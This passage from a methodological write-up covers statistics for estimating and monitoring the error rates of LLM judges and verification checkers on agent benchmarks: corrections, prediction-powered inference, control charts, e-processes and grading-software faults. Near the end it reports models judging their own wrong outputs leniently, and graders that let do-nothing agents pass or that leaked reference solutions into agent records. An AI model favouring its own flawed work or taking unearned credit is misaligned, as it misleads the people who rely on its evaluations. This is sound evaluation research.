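Estimating the false-positive rate precisely takes many labels. If the checker flags 20 of 400 known-correct verdicts, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 3.3% to 7.6%, so the prevalence of wrong verdicts could be anywhere from zero to 3.8%. With 50 flags in 1,000 known-correct verdicts, the range for the prevalence is 0.4% to 3.2%. An evaluator who ignored the checker, rechecked 400 randomly chosen verdicts and found 8 wrong would get an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%. When wrong verdicts are this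 rare, using 400 labels to correct the checker's total gives a less precise estimate than using them to count the errors directly.

In a small evaluation, the corrected score is also imprecise, because the number of false flags among so few verdicts varies by chance. For example, suppose the checker flags 12 of the agent's 120 successes in 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. The formula gives 5% ÷ 75%, or 6.7%, as the share of successes that are wrong, which is 8 successes. The corrected score is 56.6%, compared with 60.6% if the evaluator ignores the flags and 54.5% if every flagged attempt scores zero. Even if the evaluator knew both rates exactly, the number of wrong successes could plausibly be anything from 1 to 15, and the score anything from 53% to 60%.

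If a pass reviews both successes and failures, the evaluator should correct each group separately. Successes recorded by mistake make the score too high and failures recorded by mistake make it too low, so the overall prevalence of mistakes doesn't show which way to adjust the score.

### The same correction for a benchmark score

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies this algebra to a judge that grades answers directly. Sensitivity here refers to accepting correct answers, and specificity to rejecting incorrect ones:

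Corrected score = (accepted share + specificity − 1) ÷ (specificity + sensitivity − 1)

Suppose the paper's example judge, with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity, accepts 600 of a model's 1,000 answers. The corrected score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 50%. This judge overstates scores below 75% and understates scores above 75%.

The uncertainty comes from the test answers and from the labelled cases used to measure the judge's error rates (the calibration set). With p for the accepted share, θ for the corrected score, q₀ for specificity and q₁ for sensitivity, the 95% interval is approximately:

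θ ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The full method also adds one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each of the judge's two rates, makes a similar adjustment to the accepted share, and slightly shifts the centre of the interval. These changes help when samples are small.

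If the calibration set has 100 answers of each kind, the corrected interval for the example runs from 39% to 60%. The interval around the uncorrected score of 60% would be narrower, from 57% to 63%, but would exclude the corrected estimate. In simulations with this judge and these sample sizes, the corrected interval contained the true score close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true score.

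About three-quarters of the variance in the example comes from the calibration set. Running the judge on unlimited further answers would shrink the margin only from about 10 points to 9, so the evaluator needs more labels.

To divide the labelling budget, the paper recommends starting with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers. The evaluator uses it to estimate the judge's two error rates, then splits the whole budget in this ratio:

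m₀ ÷ m₁ = (1 ÷ p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁)]

With 200 labels, this gives 107 incorrect and 93 correct answers for the example, close to an even split. If the judge had accepted only 40% of answers, the split would be 144 incorrect and 56 correct.

For the verification pass in the running example, the rule would put 382 of 400 labels on correct verdicts and only 18 on wrong ones, because the correction depends so heavily on the false-positive rate. But 18 wrong verdicts would give a very poor estimate of the miss rate, so an evaluator who wants to publish both error rates needs more planted errors than the correction requires.

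The paper also asks when an evaluator would do better to drop the judge and use the human labels to estimate the score directly. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, its condition for a large labelled sample works out as follows:

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | True scores for which the corrected judge is more precise |
|---|---|
| Below 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

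The judge in the example doesn't qualify either. If its 200 labelled answers were a random sample of the model's output, they would on their own give an interval of 43% to 57%, narrower than the 39% to 60% from the corrected judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges tested met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another test of which answers people prefer.

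### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a method that doesn't need separate estimates of the two error rates. The evaluator labels a random sample of verdicts, measures how far the checker's flags overstate the number of errors there, and subtracts the difference from the total:

Estimate = flagged share of all verdicts − (flagged share of the sample − wrong share of the sample)

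Suppose the evaluator labels 400 of the 10,000 verdicts. The checker flagged 28 of the 400 (7%), but 8 of the 400 are actually wrong (2%), so the flags overstate the error rate by 5 points. The checker flagged 6.86% of all 10,000 verdicts, so the estimated error rate for the whole evaluation is 6.86% − 5%, or 1.86%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the checker is, but a bad checker makes it less precise. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gives a narrower interval than the labels alone only if the difference between flag and truth varies less from case to case than the truth does. For rare errors, this roughly means the checker must make fewer mistakes than there are wrong verdicts. The checker in the running example does not meet this condition, because it makes 494 mistakes on an evaluation with 200 wrong verdicts.

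A later version, PPI++, reduces the checker's influence when its flags are less informative:

Estimate = wrong share of the sample + λ × (flagged share of all verdicts − flagged share of the sample)

The weight λ is estimated from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the checker, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. With a very large number of unlabelled verdicts, the best weight equals the checker's precision minus the share of upheld verdicts that are wrong. In the running example, this weight is 0.285, which gives an estimate of 1.96%.

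Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method when the labelled cases are a random sample. For the running example with 400 labels, and treating the overall flagged share as exact, they give:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.2 |
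| PPI | 1.1 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.6 |

PPI++ makes the 400 labels as informative as about 540 would be without the checker. The other two methods give less precise estimates than the labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that no comparable method beats PPI++ when it uses the best weight.

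They also tested the methods on people's preferences between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ was clearly the best, but the judges were weak and may not have helped at all. A simple interval from the same 41 to 49 labels, without any judge, would have been about 23 to 26 points wide.

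PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data and n labels, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between the automated and true labels exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. The correlation in the running example is 0.52, above both thresholds, but the rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no verdicts. Mani and colleagues also found that the usual intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels set the weight and produce the estimate. Their remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results. This raises the required correlation to 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.14 for 100.

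The labelled cases must also not have influenced the checker. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the method's validity depends on predictions generated independently of the data used for the estimate. An evaluator who has tuned the checker's prompt on the labelled cases therefore needs new labelled cases for the estimate.

PPI gives a biased estimate if the share of wrong verdicts differs between the labelled cases and the evaluation. Suppose half the verdicts in the control set were wrong. The checker would flag 51.5% of the set, overstating the errors by only 1.5 points, and PPI would estimate an error rate of 5.4% for the evaluation instead of 2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 2%, provided the control cases were as easy or hard to judge as real ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports the same pattern in simulations where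 the true score was 50% on the test set and between 25% and 75% on the calibration set.

The choice therefore depends on where the labels came from. If they came from a random sample of the evaluation itself, PPI++ is usually the best option. If the evaluator has only control cases or labels from an earlier evaluation, they have to use Rogan–Gladen and assume that the error rates are the same in the current evaluation.

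### Error rates borrowed from another model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how an evaluator can rank two models in the wrong order by measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and then using them to correct the scores of every later model. An evaluator might reuse the error rates this way because labels are expensive.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly, and Qwen answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option.

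| | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Share of answers the judge accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Score corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% |

The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but only three-quarters of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with the judge's rates for Qwen gives (0.699 + 0.395 − 1) ÷ 0.383, or about 24%, because the formula attributes the judge's extra rejections to wrong answers from Gemma. Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, but the uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the correction widened that deficit to 33 points (95% interval, 19 to 49). With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the corrected deficit was 21.8 points.

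The size of the bias depends on the differences between the judge's rates for the two models:

Bias in Gemma's score = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] ÷ J

θ is Gemma's true score, each difference is Gemma's rate minus Qwen's, and J is Qwen's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is also the denominator of the correction, so a weak judge magnifies any difference. The formula gives a bias of −46 points here, which accounts for most of the error.

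Using Gemma's own error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval of −64 to +53 points for the difference between the models. PPI++ with labels for both models ranked them correctly but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24 that still excluded the true difference. These judges were unusually weak. They didn't see the final answers, and a judge that rejected faulty reasoning would be marked wrong if the answer was correct, so a typical grader with access to the answer key should do better.

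The problem also appeared in mathematics, where the two models were almost tied and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. Gemma was ahead by 0.3 points, but correcting with Qwen's error rates put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3 to 16. PPI++ put it 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included zero. So a non-significant difference in J isn't enough to justify sharing error rates between models.

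A verification pass can create a false ranking in the same way. Suppose two agents each have 2% wrong verdicts, but the checker's false-positive rate is 5% for the first and 8% for the second. The checker would flag 9.8% of the second agent's verdicts. Correcting that figure with the first agent's rates would give an estimated 5.2% wrong verdicts, more than twice the true figure. Crayton found much larger differences than this between prompt styles.

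### How much labelling a checker saves

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the number of human labels needed to estimate a model's accuracy directly with the number needed to correct a judge's estimate to the same precision. It tests eight models as judges of one another, in 56 pairings. On MMLU-Pro, using a judge reduces the number of labels needed in only 6 pairings. The largest reduction is 31%, with GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, using a judge doesn't reduce the number in any pairing.

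Correcting an accurate judge's estimate can take more labels than checking the answers directly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its estimate took four times as many labels as direct checking. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often. For the checker in the running example, the same formula gives a ratio of 0.36, so the correction needs nearly three times as many labels as a direct count.

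These ratios are optimistic because they hold only if the evaluator already knows the best way to split the labels and can find correct and incorrect answers for free. They also leave out the cost of running the judge. With that cost included, the judge saved money only if a human label cost more than $0.09 in the best of the six pairings and more than $21.55 in the worst. But the comparison uses the Rogan–Gladen correction, and PPI++ would need fewer labels.

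Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method, including PPI++, can cut the number of labels required by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice.

Sampling by the model's stated confidence gives some of the same benefit without a judge. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, dividing 200 labels among GPT-5.5's confidence groups in proportion to their size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for simple random sampling. Simple random sampling would need roughly 25% more labels to match that. Taking equal numbers from each group instead raised the error to 4.6 points.

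All these comparisons assume that the human labels are right. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct verdicts and miss 10% of wrong ones, a direct count in the running example would give a prevalence of 2.8% instead of 2%. The evaluator can apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the reviewers themselves, but only after measuring their error rates on adjudicated cases.

### When to publish a range

A corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler cites a 2003 result by the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showing this for the Rogan–Gladen formula, and finds the same in simulations that applied one set of error rates to two models when the judge's actual rates differed substantially between them. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between models. Switching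 to whichever method gives the most favourable answer does not solve the problem.

An evaluator should leave the result uncorrected if the error rates come from another model or benchmark and nobody has checked that they carry over. The same applies if the interval for the false-positive rate includes the flagged share, because the correction then can't show whether any verdicts are wrong. The evaluator can then publish the flagged share, labelled as such, next to a range for the prevalence of wrong verdicts.

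To get the range, the evaluator runs the correction with the highest and lowest plausible error rates. Suppose 1,000 known-correct verdicts put the false-positive rate between 3.8% and 6.5%, and planted errors put the miss rate between 0% and 10%. If the pass flags 6.86% of verdicts, the prevalence is then between 0.4% and 3.5%. If the evaluator knows nothing about the false-positive rate, the prevalence could be zero, but it can't exceed the flagged share divided by (1 − miss rate). With a miss rate of at most 10%, that limit is 7.6%.

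Ranges can also improve the estimate itself. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but restricts each error rate to a 75% interval calculated from the labelled cases. This prevents a handful of labels from producing implausible error rates, but adds some bias if an interval misses the true value. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. A version with separate ranges for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

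If reviewers chose which cases to check, then without further assumptions, the true share of flawed cases could fall anywhere in a very wide range. For OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the range is from 16.4%, the share of problems found to be flawed, to 88.8%, the share if every unaudited problem were flawed too.

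## Tracking the error rates over time

A checker's error rates go out of date when the checker changes or when the verdicts it reviews change. A correction that uses rates measured last year can therefore be as misleading as one that uses rates taken from another model.

### What changes the rates

Replacing the checker model is the most obvious cause of a change in error rates. Models respond differently to the same prompt and marking criteria, so Dubois and colleagues advise revalidating the entire scanner setup after changing the model. Newer models are much better at finding planted errors, as the results on CRED show, but a particular upgrade may not make a checker stricter or more accurate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about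 a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores, which suggests that a checker should be retested after even a small prompt edit.

Other upgrades make little difference. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 models as judges. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points between releases, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant.

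New models under test can also change the error rates, and so can new tasks. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges had trouble with responses from models newer than those in their training data, and that all of them did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

Revising a task's rules changes which verdicts are wrong. When CAISI decided that agents on CVE-Bench could download the target's source code, flags for doing so became false positives. Control cases labelled under the old rule would need new labels.

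A checker's overall error rate can change when the mix of cases changes, even if its error rate on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 4% of ordinary correct solutions and 30% of unusual ones. If 4% of correct solutions are unusual, the false-positive rate is about 5%. If a new generation of agents raises that share to 15%, the rate rises to 7.9%.

### Control cases and fresh samples

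A fixed set of control cases can detect a change in the checker, because the cases and their labels stay the same, but not a change in the cases that agents produce. In the last example, a control set with 4% unusual solutions would keep giving a false-positive rate of 5%, however many unusual solutions the agents submitted. To detect that change, the evaluator also needs to recheck a fresh random sample of recent verdicts.

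| Control cases | Fresh sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed | Rate changed | The checker changed, and perhaps the cases did too |
| Rate stable | Rate changed | The agents, tasks or rules changed |
| Rate changed | Rate stable | The checker changed mainly on cases that are now rare |
| Rate stable | Rate stable | Any change is too small for these samples to show |

Li (2026) used this difference in *Who Drifted* to work out whether a fall in a product's scores came from the product or from the judge. One monitor tracked the scores of new items, and another repeatedly tested the current judge on a fixed set of human-labeled items. If both raised an alarm at around the same time, Li attributed the fall to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable.

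To detect changes in the judge, the procedure needed a large enough fixed set, and the judge had to score it often enough. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the procedure detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 fixed items and one scored after every 20 new items. With 200 fixed items and one scored after every five new items, it detected the change in all 60. In a simulation where the judge became much harsher, the smaller set revealed the change so slowly that the procedure attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

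A control set can detect that a checker has changed but overstate or understate the size of the change on real cases. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the control proposals, but by only 0.11 on the wider pool, where the interval included zero. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the controls and 0.73 on the wider pool.

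A monthly fresh sample usually contains too few wrong verdicts to track the miss rate. The evaluator can use planted errors to watch for sudden changes in the miss rate, and combine a year of fresh samples to see whether the miss rate on real errors follows the same pattern.

### A control chart

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to distinguish ordinary variation from changes worth investigating. For a checker, the chart can show the number of false flags in each monthly sample of known-correct verdicts. With n verdicts and a baseline false-positive rate of p:

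Expected flags = n × p

Control limits = n × p ± 3 × √[n × p × (1 − p)]

SAS's *NPCHART Statement*, the documentation for a statistics package, puts the centre line at n × p when the baseline rate is known. With 200 verdicts (n) and a 5% baseline (p), the expected count is 10 flags, and the limits are 0.8 and 19.2. A count of 20 or more calls for an investigation, as does a count of zero, which could mean that the checker has stopped working.

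If the rate is still 5%, a sample will contain 20 or more flags only about 0.27% of the time. But the limit also lets real changes through:

| True false-positive rate | Expected flags | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.27% |
| 8% | 16 | 18% |
| 10% | 20 | 53% |

If the rate doubles, a single check will detect the change only about half the time. Three monthly checks would detect it about 90% of the time. Doubling the sample to 400 verdicts, with the corresponding limit of 34 flags, would raise a single check's chance of detecting it to 86%.

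Smaller changes take longer to find, but combining samples from several months makes them easier to detect. Over three months, the evaluator would expect 30 flags among 600 verdicts, and the limit would be 47. If the rate had risen to 8%, the combined count would reach that limit about 58% of the time.

A chart of planted errors often has much less power because the samples are smaller. With 60 planted errors and a baseline miss rate of 5%, the evaluator would expect 3 misses and investigate at 9 or more. If the miss rate doubled, a single batch of 60 would trigger an investigation only about 14% of the time.

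An error in the baseline rate can also make false alarms more likely. If the 5% came from 50 flags in 1,000 verdicts, the true rate could be as high as 6.5%. At that rate, the chance of a false alarm would be nearly 4% per check instead of 0.27%.

These limits assume that the evaluator draws a new random sample from a larger pool each time. If they rerun the same 200 cases, the checker will tend to flag the same ones, so the count will vary less and the limits will be too wide. Comparing the two runs case by case is then better. Suppose the old checker flagged 10 cases, and the new one drops one of those flags and adds nine others. The new total of 18 is within the limits. But if the two versions were equally likely to flag cases, the 10 cases on which they disagree would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 only about 2% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, which Yang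 and colleagues used to compare successive judges.

### The cost of testing every month

If an evaluator runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Testing after every new case makes false alarms more likely. Li simulated the common practice of repeating an ordinary test on a rolling window of recent results each time a new one arrives. When nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

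The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which means deciding the number of tests in advance and dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm equally among them. For twelve tests and a total risk of 5%, each test can have at most a 0.42% risk. The control chart's limit of 20 flags is the lowest that meets this standard, and it gives about a 3% chance of a false alarm over the year.

The stricter limit of 20 flags makes the test less sensitive. It catches a doubling of the rate 53% of the time, compared with 86% for a limit of 16, which is roughly the 5% level for a single test. Tracking several models or types of error adds more tests, and so more chances of a false alarm. If the evaluator keeps ten separate charts for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27% even with the limit of 20.

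Holm's correction is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold for each larger one. Yang and colleagues applied it to 18 comparisons of judges, and only two differences remained significant. Because this method needs all the p-values at once, it suits a batch of comparisons after an upgrade better than a series of monthly checks.

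With any correction, a fixed schedule can leave a change unnoticed until the next scheduled test. The evaluator should also rerun the controls whenever someone changes the checker's model or prompt, and include those extra tests in the correction.

### Testing after every case

An anytime-valid test keeps its promised false-alarm rate even if the evaluator looks at the results after every case and stops whenever they like. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, build such tests from e-processes, which work like a running total of a gambler's winnings. They use them to look for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly, but the simplest version also works for a checker's false-positive rate:

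1. Set the null hypothesis that the checker wrongly flags at most 5% of correct verdicts.
2. Choose a higher rate worth detecting, such as 10%.
3. Start with a value of 1 and take known-correct verdicts at random.
4. If the checker flags a verdict, multiply the value by 0.10 ÷ 0.05, or 2. If it upholds the verdict, multiply by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947.
5. Raise an alarm if the value reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the acceptable false-alarm risk of 5%.

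In Zhou and colleagues' notation, the value after t cases is:

Eₜ = product over k = 1 to t of p(Yₖ; q − δ) ÷ p(Yₖ; q)

Yₖ is 1 if the checker upholds verdict k and 0 if it flags the verdict. The function p gives the probability of that result for a given rate of upholding correct verdicts, q is the minimum acceptable rate (95%), and δ is the drop worth detecting (5 percentage points).

If the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947, or 1, so the gambler, who starts with $1, is playing a fair game. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were more than 5%, the gambler could stop there and average more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance is therefore at most 5%, a result called Ville's inequality. By contrast, someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true null hypothesis.

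Five false flags in a row would bring the value to 32 and trigger the alarm immediately. Ten false flags in 100 cases would bring it to about 8, which is too low to trigger it. If the rate had doubled to 10% before the test began, the alarm would come after 145 to 180 cases on average.

| Method | When the evaluator can test | Flags needed at 200 cases | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
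| Monthly tests at about the 5% level | On the planned dates | 16 | 42% over twelve tests |
| Monthly tests with a Bonferroni correction | On twelve planned dates | 20 | About 3% over twelve tests |
| E-process | After every case | 19 | At most 5%, however long it runs |

The e-process is slower to detect a change that comes late, because its value usually shrinks while the checker flags 5% of cases. After six normal months with 200 cases each, the value would typically be so low that if the rate then doubled, it would take at least another 1,100 cases to trigger the alarm.

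Zhou and colleagues handle late changes by summing e-processes that start at different times, with weights that add up to 1. An evaluator could start one every month for a year and give each a weight of 1/12. A process that started just as the rate doubled would have to reach 240 to bring the weighted sum to the alarm threshold of 20 by itself. That would take 265 to 300 cases on average, and the overall risk of a false alarm would still be at most 5%.

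The alternative rate affects which changes the test can find. With an alternative of 10%, the value tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 7.2%, so the test may never detect a rise from 5% to 7%. Some of Zhou and colleagues' versions estimate the rate from earlier cases instead of using a fixed alternative. In their simulations, the version that combined this estimate with several starting times was the most powerful of the four they tested.

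They report that a test can sometimes reach a conclusion after about 20 observations. In their simulations, it took 15 to 25 when the auditor already knew where the failures were, which an evaluator monitoring a checker will seldom know. If the evaluator chooses suspicious cases, an alarm would show that the false-positive rate is above 5% for some kind of case, but not that the overall rate has risen.

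The guarantee also depends on the formula's probabilities being accurate. If the normal false-positive rate is actually 6%, the average multiplier is about 1.01, so the game is no longer fair. An evaluator who is unsure of the baseline can use the upper end of its interval as the null hypothesis. *E-valuator* (2025) tested such methods on verifiers that score agents' work as it unfolds. One method based on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limit on two datasets, probably because it relied on estimated probabilities. *E-valuator*'s own method stayed within the limit on every dataset.

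Li's monitor of the fixed items, which also used e-processes, raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs without drift. An older sequential method, which Li calibrated on 60 other runs, also kept false alarms low but caught the switch to the more lenient Gemini model in only 8% of runs.

### Silent errors in the grading software

The software that runs the grader and stores its verdicts can also change results. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed results on two public leaderboards from their saved records, without running any agents.

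In one benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), agents change flight reservations for simulated customers. On tasks that used the reservation database, a general-purpose agent program scored 13 percentage points lower across nine models than a program written for the benchmark. But the benchmark grades an attempt only if the conversation formally ends, and the general program often stopped without ending it. The grader ran on 51% of the general program's attempts, compared with 98% of the specialised program's, and the software stored the ungraded attempts as failures.

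When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's rule, the general program's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that only required looking up information. The benchmark passes an attempt at such a task if the database is unchanged, so even an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that required a change to the database, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passing attempts included the required change. Some of the ungraded attempts were therefore real successes, but the 13-point rise overstates how many.

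The other leaderboard, τ²-bench, lets people regrade saved attempts with newer software. A correct and announced fix to its banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth and reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise rankings among 17 submissions. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The release notes listed the changes but contained no warning that old and new scores were not comparable.

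The telecom tasks had a more serious problem. The regrading program misidentified four files because it recognised only one agent name as belonging to a particular test mode, so it rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the agents had used. It printed warnings about individual tool calls but did not stop with an error, and the four scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A file with the recognised agent name kept its original score, so a control set made only from such files would have missed the problem. Control attempts should cover every agent program and file format in the evaluation.

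Faulty records can also mislead a checker directly. HAL's software added the grader's actions to the agent's record in 68% of 2,334 airline attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete reference solution. A checker reading these records could easily credit the agent with work it didn't do.

Liu proposes several inexpensive checks:

- Report the share of attempts that the grader actually scored, and count ungraded attempts separately.
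- Label every recorded action as coming from the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
- Name the versions of the grader and task data behind every score.
- Publish the verdicts that changed after regrading, and stop the program if too many tool responses differ from the original record.
- Calculate costs without counting nested records of the same model call twice, and report the ratio between the two totals. HAL had exactly doubled the cost of 70 of 134 runs.
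- Include a list of known errors in the downloadable data.

The last check matters because corrections on a website don't reach people who have already downloaded the records. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and posted notices, but they did not change the archived data. Liu's evidence shows that a score can change by tens of points without any change in the agent or an obvious software failure, but it comes from only two leaderboards, so it can't show how common these errors are.

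### A log for each check

A log lets a team work out later why a rate changed. Yang and colleagues found that letting judges debate improved accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, but they couldn't tell how much of this came from the debate because their software had recorded unreadable first-round answers as votes for option A and had not saved the original responses. Similarly, if a verification pass treated every unreadable response as "upheld", a formatting fault would look like a fall in the false-positive rate.

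The following example shows a log entry after an upgrade to the checker:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Date and reason | 5 October, new checker model |
| Versions | Checker model and settings, prompt 14, grader 2.3, task data 7, control set 4 |
| Coverage | Grader scored 99.2% of attempts; 3 checker responses unreadable |
| Known-correct controls | 21 of 200 flagged, 10.5% (7.0% to 15.5%) |
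| Planted errors | 4 of 60 missed, 6.7% (2.6% to 15.9%) |
| Fresh random sample | 200 rechecked, 3 wrong; 20 of 197 correct verdicts flagged, 10.2% (6.7% to 15.2%) |
| Test and limit | Monthly control chart, investigate at 20 flags |
| Finding | False flags rose in both samples after the upgrade |
| Action | Restored the old checker, repeated the controls and rechecked all verdicts issued since the upgrade |
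| Published results affected | Two scores withdrawn until the recheck is complete |

The intervals in this example assume one attempt per task. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections separately, both overall and for each marking criterion, with intervals that account for several results coming from the same question. The team should also save the case-level results so it can compare two versions of the checker on the same cases.

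The log should also include checks that find nothing, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an alarm came from the first test of the year or the fortieth.

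## Why methods that audit themselves are argued to be more credible

Four main arguments support trusting a verification pass more if it publishes its false flags and misses, even though it can then look worse than one that publishes neither. Each argument holds only under certain conditions.

### Testing a checker and asking it whether it is right

A self-auditing method compares the checker's decisions with evidence from outside the checker, such as planted errors, code that anyone can run, or labels from people who haven't seen those decisions. Asking a model whether its own answer is right provides no such evidence, because the model can repeat the same mistake when it checks.

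Models also tend to judge their own work leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. In tests with questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models could favour their own answers even when those were correct, but on average favoured them more strongly when they were wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found that two frontier models were poor at recognising their own wrong programs when those programs had passed the tests. Zhang presents this result, from one benchmark, as exploratory.

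A self-check can catch mistakes but can't show how many it missed. Wang's theorem on calibration rules out a useful worst-case guarantee from a model's own signals.

### Readers can discount a claim by its error rate

Suppose a leaderboard reports that 60% of outputs passed the frozen checker that Li and colleagues tested on rebuilt scientific software. In that test, the checker accepted 0.4% of invalid outputs and rejected 1.5% of valid ones. At those rates, about 60.8% of the leaderboard's outputs are valid. If both error rates are 2%, as in the smaller human check, the figure is 60.4%. The two estimates are so close that the reader doesn't need to decide which audit to believe.

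The second leaderboard publishes no error rates. If its checker could make either kind of mistake up to 10% of the time, the true share could be between 56% and 67%.

This argument depends on the control cases being labeled correctly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes tests of an automated auditor on scientific code, results and data. In the studies of results and data, the researchers read every flag on items they had built to be clean, and found that the auditor had flagged real defects they had introduced by accident. Suppose an auditor flags 10 of 200 supposedly clean items, and 6 of those 10 have real defects. Its false-positive rate is then 4 of 194, or 2.1%, instead of the apparent 5%.

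An error rate is also an average. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that good performance over many uses is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a particular conclusion (Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*). For example, a checker might miss only 2% of errors overall but never open image files. Its overall rate would be no reason to trust it on a task that requires the agent to produce a chart.

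### The method could have failed its own test

Mayo's account of severe testing is the best statement of this argument. In Mayo's 2019 summary, a conjecture has not passed a severe test if little or nothing has been done that would have refuted it. In the fuller version, the data must agree with the claim, and there must be a high probability that the claim would have done worse on the test if it were false.

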